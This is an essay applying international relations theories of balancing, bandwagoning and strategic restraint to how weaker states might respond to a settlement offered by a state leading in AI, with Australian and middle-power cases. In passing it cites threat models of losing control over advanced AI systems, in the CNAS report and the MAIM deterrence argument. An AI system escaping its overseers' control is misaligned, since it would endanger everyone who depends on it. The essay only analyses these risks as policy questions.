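# Whether weaker states would join, balance against or hedge on an AI leader's settlement

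## The offer and the choices open to weaker states

A state that gained a large lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might offer other states a settlement, meaning terms on access to its AI, benefits, security and limits on its own power. The AI leader is the state making the offer, alone or with a coalition, and the weaker states are all those behind it in AI, including some that are rich and some that have nuclear weapons. Weaker states could accept the terms, resist them or play for time. International relations scholars have long studied how states make similar choices when they face a much stronger power.

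Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, described an early version of such an offer in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would have "robust military superiority" as a stick and, as a carrot, would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei likened this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave civilian nuclear technology to countries that pledged to use it peacefully. Adversaries would become more and more isolated, until they were better off if they accepted the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

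Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out fuller terms in June 2026. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their approval of new medicines and defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence. In return, they would adopt compatible safety rules and renounce AI-powered repression. Each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", but Amodei names no court, inspectorate or voting rule that would hold the strongest member to that promise.

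### Promises between unequal states

Within a country, the weaker party to a contract can sue because courts and police have authority over both sides. States have no such authority above them. Scholars call this anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler, not disorder. A strong state that breaks its word to a weak one may damage its reputation or lose trade, but no higher authority can force it to comply.

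In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what leading states did with their new power after major wars. Such a state can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its advantage into an order that they accept. To win that acceptance, it must calm weaker states' fears of being dominated and of being abandoned. An AI leader would face both fears, because a country that had given up its own AI programme might find the leader dictating its policies, or might lose access to the leader's AI when the leader's government changed.

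Constitutions ease the same fears within states because they "limit the returns to power", so losing an election does a party only limited harm, and it can win the next one. Ikenberry argues that institutions can have some of the same effect between states, most reliably between democracies, and that a wide gap in power gives both sides more reason to build them. His argument is harder to apply to AI because the settlements he describes came after great wars, and in 1945 the European powers were badly weakened. An AI leader might make its offer to states whose armies, economies and alliances were intact.

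Ikenberry notes that weaker states may prefer to wait for a better deal if they expect the leader to decline. If a lead in AI is self-reinforcing, waiting instead brings a worse deal. But the prospect of a growing lead also makes the leader's promises harder to believe, because it will have less need to keep them later.

### What states can do, and what a leader can promise

Balancing means building up one's own strength, or allying with others, to check a stronger or more threatening state. France and Russia balanced when they allied against Germany in the 1890s. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, calls balancing alone internal balancing; in AI that would mean a national effort on chips, data centres and models. Soft balancing uses diplomatic, legal or economic means without military build-up or alliance. France, Germany and Russia did this at the United Nations in 2003 when they opposed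 the American invasion of Iraq.

Bandwagoning, or joining, means aligning with the stronger or more threatening state, for gain or for safety. Italy joined for gain in June 1940, when it declared war on a France that Germany had nearly beaten. Political scientists have disagreed about how much the term covers, as Schweller (1994) describes in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. Kenneth Waltz used it for joining the stronger coalition. Stephen Walt narrowed it to aligning with the source of danger, which is close to surrender, and found that states balance far more often than they do this. Schweller objected that Walt had examined only states under serious external threat, and so had missed those that join because they expect a reward. This objection matters for AI because Amodei's offer appeals to the desire for gain as well as to fear. Evidence that states seldom give in to threats is weak evidence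 of how they would respond to an offer of medicines and computing power.

A hedging state cooperates with a strong state while keeping alternatives in case the strong state turns hostile or unreliable. Since the 1990s, Singapore has hosted American warships without becoming a treaty ally, while building up its trade with China.

The leader can also choose strategic restraint, which means deliberately accepting limits on its power so that others will accept its lead. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which committed itself to the NATO alliance, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and a security treaty with Japan, though it kept as much freedom to act as it could.

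Security guarantees are easily confused with negative assurances. A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state against a third party. Under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, for example, each NATO member treats an attack on one as an attack on all. Extended nuclear deterrence, often called a nuclear umbrella, is a guarantee backed by the threat of nuclear retaliation. A negative assurance is a strong state's promise not to use its own strength against another state. In 1978 the United States promised, with some exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against states that had renounced them by treaty.

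An AI settlement would need both positive and negative assurances, and the negative one, that the leader will not turn on states that join it, is probably harder to make credible. According to the notes on Walt's work at Wikisum, a site of book summaries, states that ally against a common danger make naturally credible commitments because they are defending themselves anyway. A state that joins the stronger side lacks that reassurance, so the stronger partner must make sacrifices to show that it will not turn on the weaker one.

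### How large a lead AI might give

States have led in technology before, and others have usually caught up. One reason to think AI might differ is that AI can speed up AI research. By mid-2026, according to Amodei, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. If models come to do the research as well, the leader improves faster because it is ahead. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), concludes that if systems can rapidly improve themselves, and if building them still takes colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, the middle powers will never catch up. (A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China.)

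The other reason is the range of things such systems could do. Amodei imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He suggests that a nation even three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. This is an analogy, not an estimate, and Amodei heads a company that sells the technology, but it shows how large a lead some people in the industry think possible.

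The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let its holder impose its will on all others and keep that power. Whether AI could ever confer such an advantage is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon makes the best-developed case that it could not, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most tasks, but Fearon intends his argument to cover systems well beyond that.

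Fearon starts from the fact that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones. To escape that danger, the AI leader would need either a first strike that destroyed the other side's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence. A first strike cannot be rehearsed, and an enormous number of things would have to go right at once. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys and choose its moves at random. It could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the leader's territory in advance, much as traffickers move drugs. Fearon admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but argues that no policy can be assessed if the discussion allows AI any imaginable power.

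Others doubt that a technical lead turns into political power so easily. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. It also lists large-scale loss of control over the systems among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) compares the competition to a marathon to spread AI through an economy, whereas most American security officials see it as a sprint to a finish line.

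Fearon's argument is persuasive about the conquest of nuclear-armed states, but it applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons, and an AI leader would not need to conquer anyone to dictate terms on trade or access. The same lead could be far from decisive against Russia yet overwhelming against Indonesia. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that a government that expects a rival to gain a disarming capability may act on that fear even if the capability is a fantasy.

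### Where states stand in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, China is second, and everyone else is far behind. Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. In 2024 American developers produced forty notable models, Chinese developers fifteen, and European developers three. American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

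The offer presupposes a three-year lead, which neither the United States nor China yet has over the other. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and keeps its advantage in computing power. In the other, it does not tighten them, and Chinese companies catch up. If China took the lead, the United States would be one of the weaker states.

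The United States and China have both begun to gather partners. The United States is doing so through Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, and China through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. CNAS reports that the two countries' leaders also discussed AI with each other in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

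### Three kinds of weaker state

If a nuclear-armed rival refused (above all China or Russia, if the leader is American), it would be excluded from the leader's chips and from the gains of its AI, and its economy might fall further behind each year. If Fearon is right, it would not be invaded. If it accepted, it would give up the contest in what may become the main source of national power, with little hope of re-entering it if the leader broke its word. In the 2024 essay, Amodei also hoped that democracies would use superior AI to "win the information war" and to provide services that autocracies could not block, which an autocracy's ruling party could reasonably read as a plan to remove it. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), replied that the strategy makes it nearly certain that China will race too, and that both sides will cut corners on safety.

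Allies that hold a chokepoint are in a different position because the leader needs them. A chokepoint is a part of a supply chain that few suppliers control and others cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, writes that South Korea controls inputs to the AI supply chain, and RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* makes a similar case for Japan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues more broadly that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

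These allies would risk losing access to the best models if they refused, and in several cases they would strain the American guarantee their defence depends on. They would lose sales and some bargaining power if they accepted, because Amodei's terms have them share equipment freely inside the coalition and withhold it from adversaries. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary but finds that they reduce the revenue that funds the company's research. She also describes European doubts about dependence on the United States as "neither irrational nor hostile".

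Most states have neither nuclear weapons nor control of a chokepoint. If such a state refused the offer, it would forgo medicines, growth and protection against cyberattack, and its refusal might matter little to the leader. Accepting would make it dependent on systems that others could withdraw. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on safety standards, with remote off-switches for confirmed violators. This would help enforce an agreement, but a state that did not trust whoever controlled the switches would see them as a danger. Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's 2026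 plan only once, as recipients of benefits, although many are among the most exposed to AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks.

The three kinds overlap in some cases. Britain and France are American allies with nuclear weapons of their own, and India has nuclear weapons but is neither a rival nor a treaty ally of the United States.

How any of these states would respond depends on what happened to states that trusted or resisted earlier leaders, and on how long a company like ASML would stay irreplaceable once the leader's AI could help design substitutes. It also depends on whether a state whose power is still growing can bind itself, whether past guarantors kept their promises when that required sacrifice, and what governments have been willing to sign since 2025.

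## The case that weaker states would join

Weaker states have joined stronger ones for profit, because they had no other protector or supplier, and because the stronger state had accepted limits on its power. An AI leader could appeal to all these motives, though their weight would vary from state to state. A poor country might sign to get medicines and economic growth. A government with no AI industry and only one plausible supplier might sign even if it disliked the terms. Japan or the Netherlands, which could withhold something the leader needs, could refuse to sign until the leader had shown that its promises would bind it.

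### Joining for gain

Schweller disagreed with Walt about what bandwagoning means, and this led him to a theory of why states take sides. In his view, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want. Balancing is a heavy burden, so states do it only when something threatens them. Bandwagoning usually burdens them little and requires no threat, so Schweller expects it to be more common than Walt found.

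How a state behaves depends on how satisfied it is with the existing order. Schweller writes its interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much it would sacrifice to gain more and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. A state with a negative score is satisfied, and one with a positive score is revisionist, meaning it wants to change the order. The satisfied states include lions, the great powers that built the order and would fight hard for it, and lambs, which would sacrifice little either to defend or to gain. Lambs often have weak governments or divided societies, and they tend to appease a threat, join the side that is winning or stay out of the way. The revisionist states include jackals, which have limited aims and follow a stronger aggressor for a share of the gains, and wolves, which will take great risks to expand without limit.

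Schweller argues that rewards win states over more reliably than threats do. Before he attacked the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought the support of most of the powers that had opposed him. Charles II of England received £225,000 a year and a promise of territory around the Scheldt estuary. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria and Baden at the expense of their smaller neighbours. In 1807 he offered Finland and control of European Turkey to Tsar Alexander, whose army he had just beaten. The land that both rulers offered belonged to other states. An AI leader could instead offer medicines, computing power and growth, and could make the same offer to a hundred governments without taking anything from any of them.

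Leaders can also drive their followers away. States that join under duress tend to leave at the first chance. Schweller thinks the coalition that finally defeated Napoleon would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.

Some states join the stronger side because it looks like the future. Many poor countries turned to communism for this reason during the Cold War, and Schweller claims that the Sputnik satellite won over more of them than Soviet military pressure ever could. He gives no figures, but AI could plausibly have a similar effect, and a few spectacular cures might persuade more governments than any treaty text. Deborah Larson, one of the scholars he discusses, adds that states may also join for domestic reasons, since a shaky regime can use a powerful patron to end foreign subversion, weaken its rivals at home and bring in money. Amodei's terms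 would put off many such regimes because members must renounce AI-powered repression, so a leader that dropped this condition would attract more of them.

The main evidence against joining for gain comes from Walt, who studied American and Soviet aid to the Middle East during the Cold War. He concluded that aid by itself had "relatively little impact on alliance choices". But those recipients could turn to the other superpower if one cut them off, and neither superpower offered anything on the scale Amodei has in mind. Schweller shows that states do join for gain, but he chose cases in which they did, so his work cannot show how often this happens. The benefits would probably attract states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a chokepoint, but would do less to keep them in if a second supplier offered a comparable package.

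Nuclear-armed rivals are harder to win over with a share of the economic gains. Schweller holds that states choose partners above all by whether their political goals are compatible. In 1940 the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power against Germany. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would do what he could to prevent its return. A share in AI-driven growth would not give China's government what it wants in Taiwan or the South China Sea, so by this reasoning the leader would have to offer much more than Amodei proposes. States satisfied with the existing order, on the other hand, will join the side that defends it even when that side is already the stronger one. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe fit this description, provided the leader still defends the order they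 like.

### Joining for lack of an alternative

Walt thought joining was rare, but somewhat more likely when a state is too weak to affect the outcome, when it cannot find credible allies, or when the outcome of a war is no longer in doubt. Kenya or Indonesia would probably meet all three conditions if one state had a large AI lead. Neither could change the result, the only ally with comparable AI would be the runner-up, and a self-reinforcing lead would make the contest look settled. The Netherlands could affect the outcome as long as nobody else could make ASML's machines. China and Russia can threaten terrible damage on their own, so Walt's conditions give little reason to expect them to join.

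*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) applied similar reasoning to the whole international system. Wohlforth argued that unipolarity, meaning a world with a single superpower, was both durable and peaceful, contrary to the conventional view that other states would soon combine against the superpower. The American lead was so wide that a coalition would fail, and governments that could see this would not try to form one. Allies also pool their strength badly, because they must coordinate, trust one another and resist leaving the work to others. Geography made a coalition less likely too. The great coalitions of the past had formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose armies were close to their rivals, whereas two oceans separated the United States from the other major powers.

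The imbalance of power looks similar in AI. Segal estimates that the rest of the world, including China, had only a third as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025. A coalition able to match it would need China, Japan and India to share their chips and their secrets. But weaker states would have less reason than in 1999 to be reassured by the oceans between them and the strongest power, because an AI leader could disable a bank or withdraw a model from any distance.

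Wohlforth thought the main danger to the American-led system was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs. The equivalent danger in AI is that the leader would keep its best models to itself. States that had joined for lack of an alternative would suffer most, since they would have built nothing of their own.

A lead can also last without being peaceful. Wohlforth's definition of stability required both durability and peace, but Monteiro treated them separately in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He argued that a single superpower tends to end up in wars with minor powers that defy it, and that those states have no rival great power to protect them. This gives a small country a strong reason to join, but the reason is fear of the leader, and a government that joins out of fear has good reason to look for a way out.

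Wohlforth has so far been right that no coalition would form against the United States, but the American lead has narrowed anyway. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, grew rich in the US-led order, and is now the nearest rival to the United States in AI. An AI leader that wanted to avoid creating another such rival would probably offer its partners finished products more readily than the means to make them.

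### Joining because the leader restrains itself

The most hopeful argument is Ikenberry's, because it gives weaker states a reason to join other than greed or resignation. In his account, a far-sighted leader takes less than its power would allow. It sets up institutions with rules about when and how states may use their power, and it binds itself to those rules. The other states gain a voice through regular consultation and access to the leader's officials and legislators. In exchange, they accept its leadership and bind themselves to the rules too, so they stop looking for ways to undo the arrangement. The leader then needs less force to make others comply, and the rules continue to favour it after its advantage has shrunk.

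The leader's motive depends on that last step. Ikenberry assumes that the leader begins "sitting on a declining power base", a phrase quoted in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), an exchange of letters about his book. The leader gives up gains now because it expects to be weaker later and wants to lock in its position while it can.

Ikenberry tests the argument on the settlements that followed the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars.

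| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Britain | United States | United States |
| Its advantage | Strong in finance and at sea, but Russia had a larger army | Strong economy, but the other victors kept their armies and empires | Overwhelming |
| Other main parties | Mostly monarchies | Mostly parliamentary states, with Germany and Russia outside | Western democracies, and Germany and Japan under occupation |
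| How the leader offered to bind itself | Alliance and regular conferences of the great powers | League of Nations | United Nations, Bretton Woods, NATO, treaty with Japan |
| What followed | Conferences faded in the 1820s; no war between great powers until the 1850s | The US Senate rejected membership; the order collapsed in the 1930s | NATO and the main economic institutions outlived the Cold War |

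Roland (2003), reviewing Ikenberry's book, describes the British version as restraint in return for a commitment to "permanent diplomacy by conference". That arrangement required little of any state, and the monarchies could not have bound their successors to much more. The 1919 settlement was far more ambitious, and the US Senate rejected it. That rejection complicates Ikenberry's claim that democracies make the most believable partners, because the legislature that lets foreigners see and influence a democracy's decisions can also reject what its president has promised.

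The 1945 settlement is the only full success of the three, and the Soviet threat could also explain it, since frightened allies will tolerate a lot from their protector. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, answered by pointing to what happened after 1991. Realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, had predicted that the Western alliances would weaken once the Soviet Union was gone. The alliances held, and Germany and Japan did not return to strategic rivalry with the United States. This is good evidence that something besides a common enemy kept the allies together, but it does not show that the institutions did.

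Ikenberry also applies his theory to a nuclear-armed rival, the Soviet Union. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. But the Soviet Union was in deep economic trouble, it never joined the order, and NATO later expanded eastwards over Russian objections. China and Russia could reasonably read the episode as a warning. Glaser (2019) similarly argues that the concept of a liberal international order, the usual name for the system built after 1945, describes how members treat one another but explains little about their relations with outside states. Ikenberry's theory is therefore much more useful for predicting what America's allies would do than what China would do.

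### Whether institutions can hold a strong state

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called the book a "hugely successful first step" but rejected its central idea. He argues that an institution controlled by a strong state can bind weaker members but not the strong state, while an independent institution has no means of making the strong state obey. He thinks the allies stayed with the United States after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions, and that NATO's rules had little influence on their decision.

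Henry Nau pointed out in *Institutionalized Disagreement* that this explanation depends on the kind of country the United States is, which realists usually treat as secondary. Democracies share standards about when force is legitimate, so they worry less about each other's strength. Schweller was not persuaded, because the United States was a democracy both when it was isolationist and when it was interventionist, and both when it was protectionist and when it promoted free trade. If he is right, a country that joins an AI settlement is relying on the character of future American governments, which can change with an election.

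Ikenberry's defence is that the American order is open and becomes harder to leave over time. Foreign governments can watch American policy being debated in public and can lobby Congress and the agencies, so they see changes coming and sometimes prevent them. Firms, armies and ministries organise their work around the existing institutions, and exporters who depend on open trade fight to keep it. Each year the order becomes more valuable to the people inside it, and dismantling it would do more harm, even to the leader.

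Robert Jervis explained how this might work. He conceded that an institution may fail to stop a great power when it makes a decision, but argued that by then the institution may already have shaped what the power wants and can do. His best example is West Germany, which never built nuclear weapons because NATO met enough of its need for security and status. Later German governments therefore have had none to use. Jervis nevertheless found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry about the United States, which is powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence.

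This defence is uncomfortable for a state that is thinking of joining, because West Germany lost an option while the United States kept its own. An ally that closed its AI programme in reliance on a settlement would similarly lose its fallback well before the institution had done much to restrain the leader.

Schweller proposed a test. If Jervis is right, states should break with their institutions less often over time, even as the leader's power declines. The record since 2002 mostly favours Schweller, although NATO has survived. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over the objections of two major NATO allies, and from 2017 it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until that body could no longer hear cases. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry conceded that he had at first overstated the case for the order's continuity.

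### A leader that no longer needs its partners

After 1945, leaving the postwar settlement would have hurt the United States as well as its allies, because it needed their bases, markets and soldiers against the Soviet Union. An AI leader today would still need Dutch machines, South Korean memory chips and Japanese materials, so Ikenberry's reply has some force for those countries. The reply would lose that force if the leader's AI learned to design substitutes. The leader would then lose less by leaving each year, while its partners would lose more because by then they would be running their hospitals and tax offices on its models.

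A leader whose lead is growing also has less reason to offer a settlement. It has no decline to insure against, so it gains little by locking in today's terms when it could dictate better ones later. Governing unwilling people has usually required soldiers, officials and informers. If AI could do much of their work, consent would save the leader less money, and it would have less reason to make concessions in exchange for cooperation. Ikenberry found that a wide gap in power encourages such a settlement, but in his cases the leader expected the gap to close.

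Openness might last longer. Courts, newspapers and a legislature would still constrain a democratic leader, however much or little it needed Japan. But foreign governments can only lobby against plans they know about, and the most important AI work may take place inside companies or under military secrecy.

For now, the argument holds because the leader can't be sure its lead will last. A government that thinks its rival may catch up in two years is in a position much like the one Ikenberry describes, and should be willing to trade some of its advantage for terms that will last longer than the advantage does. Weaker states would therefore get the best settlement early, before anyone knows whether the lead is permanent. Countries that control a chokepoint are best placed to insist on such a settlement. A country with neither a chokepoint nor nuclear weapons would depend mostly on the leading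 state's domestic politics.

### The argument for joining today

Australia has had to think about this earlier than most states. It is a close American ally without nuclear weapons or anything comparable to ASML. On 12 June 2026 its citizens lost access to Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model, after the American government ordered Anthropic on national security grounds to cut off foreigners. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains that Anthropic knows where its users are but not their citizenship, so it could comply only by shutting the model down for everybody. Access returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

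The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* treats Australia's dependence on foreign AI as structural and recommends managing it deliberately. A companion piece, *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*, argues that because the costs are prohibitive and Australia has few natural advantages, its first priority should be to influence how the United States shares models with its allies. The centre takes the same view of the alliance as a whole in *Australia's declaration of energy interdependence* (2026), which calls independence a false choice for a country with roughly the population and output of Texas.

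Supporters of joining can point to Australia's success in gaining access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model with formidable hacking skills. According to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was among the Australian bodies that negotiated access to check for weaknesses in computer systems. A country outside the alliance would have found that access much harder to get.

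Others in Australia lost confidence after the same events. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) concludes that access depends on sovereign authority, regardless of any assurances from markets and partnerships. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, from the same outlet, argues that the government should reserve a share of the capacity in foreign-owned data centres and build an Australian-owned model. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* agrees with the advocates of dependence that competing in every area is unrealistic, but also with their critics that a foreign government can withdraw access without recourse.

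Ikenberry thinks a voice in the leader's decisions makes a lead tolerable, but that voice is also hard to obtain. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* observes that Australia does well in forums that draft principles, whereas export licences and chip thresholds now decide much of what matters. Public support for the alliance is slipping as well. In United States Studies Centre polling, the share of Australians who think the alliance makes them less secure rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2026.

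Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case that middle powers in general should join. He starts with competition, arguing that firms with weaker AI may lose to firms with better AI, officials may be overwhelmed by machine-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers will use stolen or near-frontier models whatever AI the defender has. He thinks building a rival system is hopeless, because even the most ambitious middle-power projects aim for the computing capacity America had a year ago. He considers a national champion that is always about to catch up worse than none, because it fails slowly and gives ministers an excuse to wait.

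Leicht proposes that each country's government host data centres and that, in return, the American developers guarantee AI capabilities to the state and fair terms to its companies. He identifies three risks. Suppliers might raise prices, which a buyer can resist by keeping the ability to switch. They might divert scarce computing power to customers they value more, and since nobody can stockpile AI, the buyer needs several suppliers and some data centres of its own. They might also cut the country off. Leicht thinks no buyer can eliminate that last risk without unacceptable sacrifices, but he recommends secure national facilities for defence and a European company such as Mistral as a shared fallback.

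Leicht and Ball (2026) make the positive case in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI, and Leicht also co-wrote a proposal for promoting American AI exports, so both know the exporter's side well.

The case for joining does not depend on the leader being generous. Leicht thinks a cut-off is very unlikely because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years. Washington did impose one in June 2026, though only for a few weeks. His reasoning is strongest while several American companies compete for customers and need foreign revenue and sites for data centres. A leader that no longer needed that revenue or those sites could break the contract with little harm to itself.

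## The case that weaker states would balance

A state strong enough to protect its partners is also strong enough to coerce them, and its intentions can change faster than its strength. Many scholars of international relations therefore expect weaker states to resist a powerful leader whatever it promises, at least while they have the means.

### Power and threat

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of this argument in 1979. He reasoned that under anarchy each state must look first to its own survival. His *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* treats power as a means that may be useful, whereas earlier realists had described statesmen as always wanting more of it. It argues that a state with too little power invites attack, while one with too much frightens others into arming and combining against it.

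Waltz argued that a state that can choose should join the weaker of two coalitions. The weaker coalition needs its help, while the stronger one may win without it and would then have little reason to treat the state well. He added that this holds only if the weaker coalition can grow strong enough to deter an attack. If an AI lead were as hard to match as Wohlforth thought American power was, Waltz's argument would give a state no reason to balance.

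Stephen Walt also expects states to balance, but against threats rather than power alone. He measures threat by a state's total power, its nearness, its offensive capability and its perceived intent. He argues that Germany's enemies attracted more allies in the world wars because Germany was more threatening, even though they were stronger. If states responded to power alone, the weaker side should have attracted the most allies. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary, and the United States still joined the stronger side. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1.

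Walt, in *The origins of alliances*, tested this on the alliances that Middle Eastern states formed between 1955 and 1979. He compared five explanations: balancing, bandwagoning, shared ideology, foreign aid, and political influence by one state inside another. Balancing against threats fitted the record best. The royal families of Saudi Arabia and Jordan, for example, were old enemies, but the two states drew together in the early 1960s against Nasser's Egypt, which was nearby and hostile to Arab kings. They feared Egypt more than the United States or the Soviet Union, although both superpowers were far stronger. Like Walt's findings on aid, this evidence comes from a period when a second superpower was usually available.

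Walt argues in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that joining a stronger power is dangerous because it means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". A state is safer with partners that could not dominate it. It also has more influence in the more vulnerable coalition, because that coalition needs its help more. By this reasoning, South Korea would get more concessions for its memory chips from a coalition that was behind in AI than from one that was ahead.

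### How threatening an AI leader would look

Suppose that the leader is the United States. Walt's components then look different to each kind of weaker state.

| Component | China or Russia | Japan or the Netherlands | Kenya or Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | Very high | Very high, but partly dependent on their exports | Very high |
| Nearness | An ocean away, with bases and allies nearby | Distant; China or Russia is nearer | Distant |
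| Offensive capability | Extreme if AI endangers their nuclear forces, otherwise limited | Very high | Very high |
| Perceived intent | Hostile | Mostly friendly, but less reliable since the June 2026 cut-off | Uncertain |
| What the theory predicts | Balancing | Siding with the leader against the nearer threat | No clear prediction |

The prediction that weaker states would balance is strongest for China and Russia, and American advocates of an AI lead have done little to make that lead seem less hostile. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that Amodei hoped democratic superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991". A Russian government would associate that year with the collapse of the Soviet state.

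A theory of balancing predicts that Japan would sign an American settlement. China is much closer to Japan than the United States is, has a large navy and claims islands that Japan governs. Japan could therefore sign to balance against China, even though the United States is stronger than China. Poland could do the same against Russia. If China were the AI leader instead, Japan would face all four components of threat at once and would have strong reason to resist.

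Walt's theory is much less helpful for predicting how Kenya or Indonesia would respond. Distance would not protect them from a cyberattack, and an essay in Lawfare describes a leader sending the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings against its adversaries' cyberdefences. But such a leader might not be hostile to Kenya, and Walt doesn't explain how to weigh very high capability against low hostility.

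A settlement can mainly change how weaker states see the leader's intentions, since the leader cannot change its location and is unlikely to give up much of its power. If Waltz is right that states respond to power itself, no treaty text will stop them from balancing. If Walt is right that states balance against threats, which depend partly on perceived intentions, good terms could work, provided that weaker states believe the leader will keep them.

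### Who would pay for balancing

Even states that agree about the danger may fail to act on it because of the free-rider problem. Suppose that ten states would each gain 100 from a check on the leader, and that the check costs 300. Together they would gain 1,000, but no state would spend 300 alone to gain 100. Each would gain from paying a share of 30, but would gain more if the other nine paid for everything. An AI leader could make the problem worse by offering each state a separate deal, because every state would benefit from a check on the leader's power, but only those that signed would get its medicines and computing power.

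A very large state can get around this problem by acting alone. If checking the leader were worth 500 to China, China would cover the whole 300 itself, and smaller countries could benefit without offending the leader. Balancing would therefore most likely mean China making the effort while smaller countries quietly free-ride. They would then depend on China's willingness to continue, and on how China behaved if it caught up with the leader.

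In *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, Christensen and Snyder argue that Waltz's theory explains why balances keep forming but not what any particular state will do. They argue that this depends on whether governments expect attackers or defenders to have the advantage. Before 1914, European governments expected attackers to win quickly, so they tied themselves tightly to allies whose defeat would have left them exposed. In the 1930s they expected defences to hold, and each left others to deal with Germany, which scholars call buck-passing. By the same logic, governments would combine against an AI leader if they expected it to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, but would be more inclined to wait for someone else to act if they expected AI to spread slowly.

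How a state could balance also depends on its resources. China can run a rival AI programme. Countries with less money could pool their data centres and researchers, or form a counter-coalition around China, though that might only replace one dominant partner with another. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could deny the leader chipmaking machines, materials or memory chips, which would harm it more than anything their armed forces could do. A nuclear-armed rival could threaten the leader's AI project directly.

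### Threats against the leading project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats already restrain any state that seeks to dominate through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

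Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a state that is close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state might be able to dictate to everyone if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so its rivals have reason to disable the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotage is much easier than protecting against it. In their view, a government that understands this will not bid for dominance, because it will expect to fail. The deterrent requires no treaty, only that each side recognises its own vulnerability.

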